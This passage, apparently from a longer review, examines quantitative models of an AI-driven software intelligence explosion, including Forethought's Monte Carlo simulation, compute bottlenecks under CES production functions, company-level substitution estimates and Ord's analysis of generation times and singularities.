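Eth and Davidson had made similar adjustments more loosely. They thought that post-training and greater capability might each raise r by up to a factor of two, so they estimated a range of roughly 1 to 4 under present conditions. They then halved that range to 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed computing power. As one cross-check, they looked at algorithms in general, including many unrelated to AI. The median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives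 an r of about 4. They advise taking that number with "an especially large grain of salt".

A more basic objection to converting intelligence into copies is that a much smarter AI system may not be equivalent to any number of ordinary ones, just as perhaps no number of average physicists could have done what Einstein did. Davidson's defence is that the conversion proceeds in small steps. One can ask how many average researchers would match somebody slightly better than average, then assume that each further step up in ability is worth the same multiple. This avoids comparing Einstein directly with average physicists, but the estimate then depends on that assumption holding far beyond the range of ability that anyone has observed. The estimate of r is too low if later steps are worth more than earlier ones, and too high if they are worth less.

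### Adding a jump and a ceiling

The equation for dA/dt has no starting pace built into it and no upper limit. Forethought adds both. When AI takes over the research, software progress jumps to some multiple of its recent pace. From then on, the simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time, and after each one it updates the doubling time T by the rule

next T = T · 2^(αλ · (1/r − 1))

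Here α is the share of software progress that comes from thinking rather than from computing power for experiments. Forethought assumes it is one half, so with λ at 0.6, αλ is 0.3. Since extra AI labour now increases only one of the two inputs, the r in this formula is αλ/β rather than λ/β. When r is 1, the exponent is zero and the doubling time stays the same.

After each doubling, r also falls by a fixed amount, which Forethought chooses so that r is exactly zero when software reaches its limits. A run with an r of 1.2 at the start therefore accelerates at first, holds its pace for a moment when r passes 1, and then slows down. The whole procedure takes four lines of code and needs four inputs:

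| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| αλ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up depends on how much research labour "full automation" provides. Forethought defines it as replacing every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which raises the total amount of thinking 900-fold. Progress should speed up by much less than that, because experiments still take computing power and parallel researchers still repeat each other's work. Under the assumptions above, making researchers 30 times as fast multiplies the pace by 30^0.5, or 5.5, and having 30 times as many multiplies it by 30^0.3, or 2.8, for a combined speed-up of 15-fold. Making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers because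 a faster researcher, unlike an additional one, doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

Forethought compares this with a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly, they expected overall AI progress to become two to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of five. That mean corresponds to software progress becoming ten times as fast. Their answers to questions about separate sources of gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply a 28-fold speedup for software. Forethought uses a median of eight, lower than both software figures, because weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and used up some of the easier improvements before full automation.

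### How far software could still improve

Software must have limits, since no program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a human expert. Forethought estimates the distance to those limits in two stages, the first of which ends at the efficiency of human learning. If the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, then 30 years of learning, or about 10^9 seconds, take 10^24 operations. The paper assumes that the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10^28 operations to train. Human learning would then be 10,000 times as efficient, which is four factors of ten. To allow for uncertainty, Forethought uses a range of two to six factors of ten.

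It then estimates how much more efficiently than a human a system could learn. The largest potential gain comes from using more data, because people see very little for the size of their brains. Developers of language models have found that about 20 pieces of training data for each adjustable number in the model works best. The brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. A system with more data might reach the same ability with between a tenth and a hundred-thousandth of the computation. Better-prepared lessons might improve efficiency by a further factor of 3 to 300, escaping the brain's physical constraints by 3 to 100, and better learning algorithms by 3 to 30. Three smaller improvements, such as AI systems sharing their thoughts directly instead of through language, contribute a factor of roughly 3 to 10 each.

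Multiplied together, these gains come to between four and 14 factors of ten. Forethought considers the top of this range extremely high and suspects that some of the gains overlap, so it lowers the maximum from 14 to ten. The two stages together give six to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute (the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency) has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this total is equivalent to six to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

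Even the low end is far beyond anything on record. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is less than three factors of ten. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it concerns how little training developers need to reproduce an old level of ability, and that amount must reach a minimum quite soon. Forethought is estimating how much more ability developers could get from a given amount of computing power, and there is much less historical data on that.

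### The results

Forethought ran the model many times, each time with new random values for the four inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. It drew the distance to the limits uniformly from between 6 and 16, and the other three inputs from log-uniform distributions, in which a value between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 4 and 8.

Forethought made two further assumptions to express the results in years of progress. The first is that software has recently doubled every three months. Epoch AI put the doubling time for training efficiency at eight or nine months. Forethought lowered this to six months to include post-training, then to three because greater capability makes each gain worth more. The second assumption is that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from computing power. With the chips fixed, three years of overall progress therefore require six years'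 worth of software progress.

In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress fitted into one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. In 41% of all runs, three years of progress fitted into four months or less, and in 12% ten years did. Forethought rounds these results to 60%, 20%, 40% and 10%, and advises readers to trust at most one significant figure. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, or between GPT-3.5 and the reasoning model o3. The company in the scenario would make an advance of that size starting from systems that already match its own researchers.

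### What drives the results

The first and most quoted of these probabilities hardly depends on the feedback loop. If the pace jumps when AI takes over and then stays constant until software reaches its limits, three years of progress in one year requires an initial speed-up of at least six, and ten years requires at least 20. The chances of these two outcomes then follow directly from the range Forethought chose for the initial speed-up and the 40% chance that the limits are less than ten years' worth of progress away.

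| Outcome | Constant pace after the jump | Full simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years of progress in 1 year | 10% | 18% |
| 3 years of progress in 4 months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years of progress in 4 months | 0% | 12% |

The feedback loop barely changes the overall chance of three years of progress in one year, because the runs that speed up after the initial jump roughly offset those that slow down. It has a much larger effect on the extreme outcomes. It nearly doubles the chance of ten years of progress in one year. Ten years in four months would be impossible without it, since that requires 60 times the recent pace and the largest initial speed-up is 32 times.

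With all four inputs at their medians, progress accelerates only a little. The first doubling takes about 11 days, and the second is 3% shorter. Because r falls steadily from 1.2 to zero, it reaches 1 after only a sixth of the distance to the limits. By then the pace is perhaps 15% to 35% higher than just after the jump, depending on how years of progress are converted into doublings, and afterwards it declines. A higher starting r makes progress accelerate faster and for longer. If r starts at 2.4, the second doubling is 11% shorter than the first, and acceleration continues for well over half of the distance.

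The assumption that r falls in a straight line is therefore important, and Forethought says it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen early, for instance if improvements needed enormous experiments that the company couldn't run. Or they might stay close to their present level until software was within a factor of ten of its limits. If r stayed at 1.2 for 40 doublings, the pace would quadruple.

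Forethought also ran a version of the simulation in which AI takes over research gradually. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years rose to 32%. This version starts earlier, so it uses a median r of 1.7 and limits three orders of magnitude further away. Forethought thinks these changes explain the increase. This fits the pattern in the table, where r and the limits matter mainly for the extreme outcomes.

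### Are the inputs just guesses?

Critics have complained that the simulation looks much more rigorous than its inputs are, and that readers who see equations, probability distributions and a Monte Carlo simulation may well assume the forecast has more evidence behind it than it does. For example, Forethought admits that the size of the gain from better learning algorithms is hard to know and then proposes a factor of 3 to 30, but nothing in the paper rules out 300 or three million. The known physical limits of computation are too remote to narrow the range.

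Davidson has conceded much of this. He described the entry for learning algorithms as a catch-all for improvements that the other entries missed, and said he got the numbers for this part by asking knowledgeable people to guess. He agreed that a wider range would be reasonable and would make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he disagreed that the model is needlessly complex. It has only four inputs, and the paper is long because it approaches each of them from several directions. Stating the guesses as numbers also lets other people replace them, and Forethought has an online tool for this.

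That last point is useful because it lets readers check which guesses matter. When another reader questioned the limits, Davidson reran the simulation with up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year didn't change much, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. So the limits, which are the least supported input, have little effect on the main result but a large effect on how extreme progress might get.

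The initial speed-up is a more serious problem, because the main result depends almost entirely on it. If every value in Forethought's range were half as large, the constant-pace calculation would give a 35% chance of three years of progress in one year, instead of 60%. An error of that size is quite possible, since the same five researchers gave survey answers that differed almost threefold depending on how the question was put. The formula's 15-fold figure isn't independent evidence, because it depends on assumed values of α and λ, and Forethought knows of no good evidence for the value of λ. The formula would give a speed-up of 5 if α were 0.3 instead of 0.5, and 45 if α were 0.7.

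The estimated probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate is also less informative than it sounds. It is the share of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 that lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale. With a median of 0.8 and an equally wide range, it would be 40%. The adjustments could easily shift the median by that much, so the 60% probably means only that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

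The forecast's most modest claim, that AI could produce a few years of progress in one, holds up best. It would be quite plausible if AI systems could do all of the research and progress became several times as fast when they took over, because even returns somewhat below the threshold would not slow progress immediately. The size of that initial speed-up depends on whether an enormous increase in AI labour can make up for a fixed number of chips. Forethought's formula assumes that labour can substitute for computing power to some extent, however scarce computing power becomes relative to labour. If it can't, Forethought's estimates of both the initial speed-up and r are too high.

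## Computing power as a limit

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. A company whose AI systems did all the research could soon have far more ideas than it could test. If extra labour can't make up for the shortage of chips, an r above 1 may not be enough for an explosion.

### A ceiling on research effort

Economists often describe inputs that can partly replace each other with a formula called the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Applied to research, it is

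R = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power for experiments, L is human or AI research labour, and R is the research effort they produce together, which replaces E in Jones's equation. If all three are measured relative to today, each starts at 1. The weight a then equals the share of the research budget spent on computing, provided the company spends efficiently.

The exponent ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, the inputs simply add up. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes K^a · L^(1−a), the kind Forethought used in its simulation. If ρ is a very large negative number, R is no higher than the scarcer input. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ) and is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

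Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Let a be 0.5 and ρ be −0.2, and keep K at 1. The formula becomes

R = [0.5 + 0.5 · L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks. With 1,000 times as much labour, it is about 0.25 and R is about 10. As labour grows without limit, it approaches zero and R approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Research effort therefore can't rise more than 32-fold until the company gets more chips, no matter how many AI researchers it runs or how fast they think.

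The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. In this table, a is again 0.5, and the last column gives the return to research needed for progress to keep accelerating.

| ρ | σ | R with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling on R | r needed at 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1,001 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 17 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 5.0 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
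| 0 | 1 | 32 | None | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 266 | None | 1.03 |

The ceiling, a^(1/ρ), also depends heavily on a, though Davidson treats a as less important than ρ. With ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 if a is two-thirds, roughly Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI, and rises to 243 if a is one-third. A company that already spends most of its research budget on chips therefore has much less to gain from a large increase in labour. Duplicated work would lower the gain further. With λ at 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research effort makes progress only eight times as fast.

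### Why r above 1 may not be enough

The condition that r exceed 1 assumes that doubling AI labour doubles research effort. In the CES formula, 1% more labour raises R by only s per cent, where s is labour's share of the sum in square brackets. The growth exponent is then 1 + sλ − β, and progress accelerates only if s · r is above 1. When a is 0.5, s starts at one half, so r has to be above 2. (Forethought includes this half in its own definition of r, which is why its threshold is still 1.)

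If ρ is negative, s falls as labour increases, and the required r rises. With a = 0.5 and K = 1, the required r is 1 + L^(−ρ).

Acceleration can therefore end long before research effort gets near its ceiling. Forethought's median starting value of 1.2 corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4. If ρ is −0.2 and AI labour grows from today's level in step with efficiency, progress stops accelerating once labour has grown a little over fivefold, when R is about 2.2. In Forethought's scenario, full automation raises labour 900-fold at once. With the same ρ, r would then have to be about 4.9 for progress to accelerate. Research effort would still jump tenfold, compared with 30-fold if ρ were 0, so the company would get a burst of fast progress that later faded.

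Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the long-run conditions for an explosion when the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, labour eventually accounts for nearly all of R, and an explosion again requires r to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's fixed share has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, R can't pass its ceiling, so an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises. But with a negative β, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

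### Would a shortage of chips stop an explosion?

The argument that it would appears in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which starts with a concession. If researchers' effort were the only input, Epoch AI's earlier estimates of r would make an explosion about as likely as not. But the authors think that research needs both effort and data from experiments. Among the kinds of software they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments as well as the fastest software progress, both at about three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, while accepting that it doesn't tell us how far labour could replace them. (The post comes from Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose authors don't necessarily speak for the institute.)

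Epoch AI's authors borrow a figure from American manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. They argue that a value this low would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't tell how they reached this conclusion, but the condition on s · r offers one possible derivation. A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.43. If labour and computing power start with equal weight, acceleration then ends before labour has grown tenfold for any r below about 3.7. The claim is therefore reasonable if the manufacturing figure applies to AI research. Epoch AI's authors admit that their evidence is poor and that σ could be 1 or higher in AI research, but they would treat an explosion as unlikely by default.

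Davidson accepts that ρ may be negative but doubts that the rest of the economy is a good guide to its value. The estimates he has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. These estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

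Estimates of ρ also depend on the time allowed for adjustment. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to 0, and Jones has suggested that this is because firms gradually invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI systems that think very quickly might need only days or weeks to reorganise research around scarce chips. For example, they might rely more on tiny experiments or concentrate on the kinds of improvement that need the least computing. Davidson thinks only one of these approaches has to work.

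Davidson also considers the implied ceilings too low. He finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible because unlimited brilliant researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. If he is right, ρ cannot be below about −0.3, which excludes much of the range that economists report. His judgement is an intuition about a situation that nobody has observed, though he discussed it with AI researchers. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

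Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that each experiment can come to require less computing power. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If K stands for the number of experiments, it rises in proportion to A, just as AI labour does. R then rises in the same proportion whatever the value of ρ, and the condition is again that r exceed 1.

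A sceptic can reply that experiments on models of a given ability become less useful as the best models improve. Progress may instead depend on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which better algorithms don't increase. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power over the past ten years. The world could therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but the comparison uses the worldwide supply of chips. The leading companies' own supply probably grew faster, so they may not have had to run fewer near-frontier experiments.

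Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the exact value within this range makes little difference until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude. That is roughly true of the pace of research, since at 1,000 times the labour, R is 10 for a ρ of −0.2 and 32 for a ρ of 0. It is less true of acceleration, which at that point requires an r of 5 if ρ is −0.2 but only 2 if ρ is 0. Davidson gives a very tentative 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

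### Data from four companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024, which gave them fewer than 30 yearly observations in all. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wanted to do. The mix should then respond to prices as follows:

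ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of computing power, so σ is the percentage by which the ratio of computing power to staff rises when w rises by 1% relative to p. The authors assume that AI did none of the research in this period, so L is the number of staff.

Their alternative version replaces computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, K/T, where T is the computing power a company used for training its models. A given amount of research computing then pays for fewer experiments as models get larger. This adds a term to the equation:

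ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The two versions give opposite answers, and Whitfill and Wu get the same split when they change the data:

| Data | σ using computing power | σ using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

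With computing power as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1, so labour could easily replace chips. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in this model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The results diverge because the two inputs had opposite price trends relative to wages. Computing power became much cheaper, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a smaller share of their costs, which is how a company behaves when it can substitute one input for another. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If experiments are the input, the same fall in the wage share means that companies spent more of their budgets on something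 that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

Both estimates have weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu say their checks give qualitatively similar results, but adjusting the price of computing lowers the first estimate from above 1 to 0.89. The estimate for 2020 onwards is above 1 but has a standard error of 0.67. The second estimate has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

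The true ratio may have been very different. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, with the rest going to experiments. An error in the assumed ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

Whitfill and Wu argue for the second version by pointing out that adding T to the equation changes the estimate of σ enormously, which it shouldn't do if raw computing power were the right input. But they calculated K from T, so T was almost bound to matter, which weakens the test. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

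How much computing power limits research depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu's model allows for smaller experiments but assumes that the ratio of their size to that of large runs stays fixed. If AI systems became steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, they would loosen the limit without any new chips.

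### Improvements that need large training runs

The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the combined effect of algorithmic improvements can be difficult to predict. Most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested on a small Transformer cut the computing power it needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other advances they didn't test, the total at small scale stays below 100. Ho and Besiroglu's team had estimated a factor of 22,000 for the period from 2012 to 2023.

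Scale explains much of the gap. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much computing power as the LSTM to reach one level of performance, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the scale of 2023 training runs, the total saving is about 3,360-fold. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data contributes 3.7. The saving from this rule also grows with scale, while most of the other changes save about the same proportion at any scale.

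The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so small errors in the slopes have large effects on the total. Researchers have also published little on how best to scale up an LSTM, so better settings might narrow the gap. Still, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain even when the team varies the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction.

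If these results are even roughly right, past estimates of r may not apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. A developer limited to small training runs of about 10^16 operations would have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms over the same 11 years, or about 31% a year. Dividing this by the growth of OpenAI's research inputs, as in the earlier estimate of 0.96, gives an r of about 0.24. The calculation mixes periods, so the exact value means little, but much of the measured efficiency growth depended on larger training runs.

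The measured growth rate also depends on which older design serves as the comparison. For example, the efficiency of a series of ever larger models with the same modern design would seem to rise by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the modern design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models would show no growth in efficiency, because their advantage would stay twofold every year. The 63% growth would come from larger training runs rather than new inventions, so it would stop if the runs stopped growing.

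Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could do to an explosion. Models of AI progress usually assume that capability is C = A · T, so better algorithms can make up for a lack of training compute. They consider this alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 leaves capability at T², or 10,000, because min(A, T) is still 100. The usual formula would have given 100,000. If training compute then doubles, capability rises fourfold to 40,000, since the better algorithms are already available to use it.

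A company in this position might have AI researchers that find new algorithms at an accelerating rate, but those algorithms might not produce better AI researchers until the company could afford larger training runs. Good algorithms could also be harder to find without large runs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an excellent method may look mediocre in a small run, so researchers who lack chips might discard it.

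Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more optimistic explanation, which economists call directed technical change. Past improvements may have worked best at large scale because developers expected computing power to keep growing and looked for methods that would exploit it. They had little reason to look for methods that needed more computing power than they were going to have, and couldn't have tested them anyway. With a fixed stock of chips, AI systems might instead look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't rule this out, because the leading developers never faced a long period without growth in computing power.

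### If computing power grows more slowly

In practice, growth in computing power is more likely to slow down than to stop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The paper assumes that progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments and not on labour, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. The forecast therefore shows what would happen if computing power were the limit, but it isn't evidence that computing power is the limit.

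In their model, the horizon is proportional to (A · T)^γ, so it grows at γ times the combined growth rate of algorithms and training compute. In the long run, algorithms grow at r times the growth rate of computing power for experiments. If computing power for training and for experiments both grow at the rate g, then

growth of the horizon = γ · (1 + r) · g

Halving g halves the horizon's growth rate and so doubles its doubling time. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so the new doubling time would be about 14 months. The paper also considers a version in which human researchers matter and their number keeps growing. In that version, halving g lowers the horizon's growth rate by about 45% instead of 50%, so the doubling time would be nearly 13 months.

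The prediction depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which includes models of different sizes built with much the same methods. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so doubling training compute alone lengthens the horizon by roughly 37%. After they adjusted for how efficiently developers had split compute between model size and data, a single slope fitted all the models well (R² = 0.95). But the gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

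For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which computing power keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend implies. If AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. There is some evidence from the largest models that γ falls with scale. If it does, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

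## The time each round of improvement takes

A better algorithm doesn't speed up AI research until somebody builds it into a working system, and training a new model takes months. The equations for AI that does all the research leave out this wait, as if every improvement made research faster immediately. Ord thinks this is a serious omission. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and argues that progress can't become infinitely fast unless this time shrinks towards zero.

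### Machines that design faster machines

Suppose AI systems design the chips they run on, and need two years to make chips twice as fast. On the new chips they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. This is Ord's simplified version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher.

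The original, which Solomonoff (1985) published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is about how many AI researchers money can buy. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that a computer science community twice as large would halve it in two. His equations are

dc/dt = R · x and d(ln x)/dt = k · c

Here c is the size of the community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers, and k is 0.173, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025, machines equivalent to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year on them makes R equal to 0.1, and c then reaches infinity after about 11 years. It takes about 4.5 years with ten times the spending and about 21.5 years with a tenth of it.

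Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down before that point, though he still thought a hundredfold expansion within the 11 years very likely. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier case in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. In 1960, three researchers fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population data, and it gave 13 November 2026 as the date the population would become infinite.

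In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec asked how strong the feedback between computing power and knowledge must be to produce a singularity. In his model, computers produce knowledge, and knowledge makes computers more powerful. If computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, the result is a singularity. Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. Computing power proportional to knowledge gave only exponential growth, but to his surprise, computing power proportional to the square of knowledge was enough for a singularity.

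The same boundary appears when we count generations of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on. Ten rounds take almost six years, a thousand take 15, and a million take almost 29. The total grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds take 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds about 3.3 years.

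### Acceleration without a singularity

To find the exact boundary for continuous growth, Ord starts from a general equation, dA/dt = f(A), where f can be almost any function. A small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A reaches a singularity at t*, provided f stays above zero as A grows. Otherwise growth would stop. For the power laws that most models use, the integral is finite whenever the growth exponent is above 1, so any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. This isn't true of all functions.

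If dA/dt = A · ln A, with time in years and A starting at 10, A reaches 100 after about 8 months, 10,000 after 17, 10^8 after 25 and 10^16 after 33. The number of zeros and the proportional growth rate both double about every eight months, but A never reaches infinity in finite time. If the equation is dA/dt = A · (ln A)² instead, A reaches infinity after about five months. Moravec (2003) found the same contrast in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He also found that multiplying A · ln A by further nested logarithms, such as ln(ln A), gives still faster growth without a singularity.

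Growth like A · ln A could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and they learn a little from each other, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A. But Ord acknowledges that duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push growth out of this narrow range. If continuous equations were all that mattered, he would treat this kind of growth as an interesting footnote.

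### Separate rounds of improvement

Most of the mathematics treats growth as continuous. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), for example, derives conditions for a singularity but leaves out the versions with separate steps. Ignoring the steps is often harmless. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to go round, so the volume rises in steps too short for most people to notice. The steps are harder to ignore when each round of improvement takes months.

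With separate rounds, the equation becomes

A after the round = A before the round + f(A before the round)

Suppose A starts at 1, f(A) is A², and every round takes six months. The table gives the average doubling time over each round.

| Months since the start | A | Doubling time during the last round | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 12 | 6 | 3.8 months | 6 months |
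| 18 | 42 | 2.1 months | 6 months |
| 24 | 1,806 | 1.1 months | 6 months |
| 30 | 3.3 million | 17 days | 6 months |
| 36 | 11 trillion | 8 days | 6 months |

This growth is very fast, but A is finite at every date. That is true for any choice of f, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each one adds a finite amount. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time in units of six months, reaches infinity after six months, when the version with separate rounds has just reached 2.

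A fixed delay has the same effect on Jones's equation. Li and colleagues let better software speed up research only after a delay D, and found that no singularity occurs, however short D is. If r is above 1, growth still accelerates, and the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by about r in each period of length D. For example, if r is 1.4 and D is six months, A might go from 10^10 to about 10^14 in six months and to almost 10^20 in the next six.

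A singularity becomes possible again if the rounds get shorter. Ord proves that A then has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and together they take A past every level. Without the first condition, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. Without the second, A stays bounded no matter how many rounds take place. Solomonoff's simplified example meets both conditions, but it would also meet them if each round added a fixed amount to A instead of doubling it.

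Enormous gains per round can't produce a singularity if the rounds shorten too slowly. In the first of Ord's two extreme examples, the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth round, about two months in, it has 620 digits. This process never reaches a singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... months, grows without limit. In the second example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. These times add up to about 100 months, so there is a singularity after a little over eight years.

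But the process with the singularity is far slower for almost all of that time, and after five years it has added only about 90 to A. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much A grows in the first months or years, the period most forecasts cover.

### Why doubling time misleads

In the table of six-month rounds, the doubling time falls from six months to eight days, although the generation time never changes. The two are related by

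doubling time = generation time / log₂(A after the round / A before it)

so the doubling time can fall because rounds get shorter or because each one achieves more. A falling doubling time shows that growth is faster than exponential. It doesn't show that growth is heading for a singularity, which depends on the rounds getting shorter. In Solomonoff's example the doubling time also halves repeatedly, but each halving takes half as long as the one before. In the table, each halving takes roughly another six months, so the doubling time never reaches zero.

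Ord gives a more realistic example. Suppose some measure of AI, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. A would be over a thousand times its starting level after a year, but it would remain finite at every date. Someone who fitted a power law to the first three months would expect infinite progress within about two more months.

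Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we already know what kind of equation applies. He would still count a growth exponent above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, but would also want to know how the exponent was changing and how much shorter the rounds could get.

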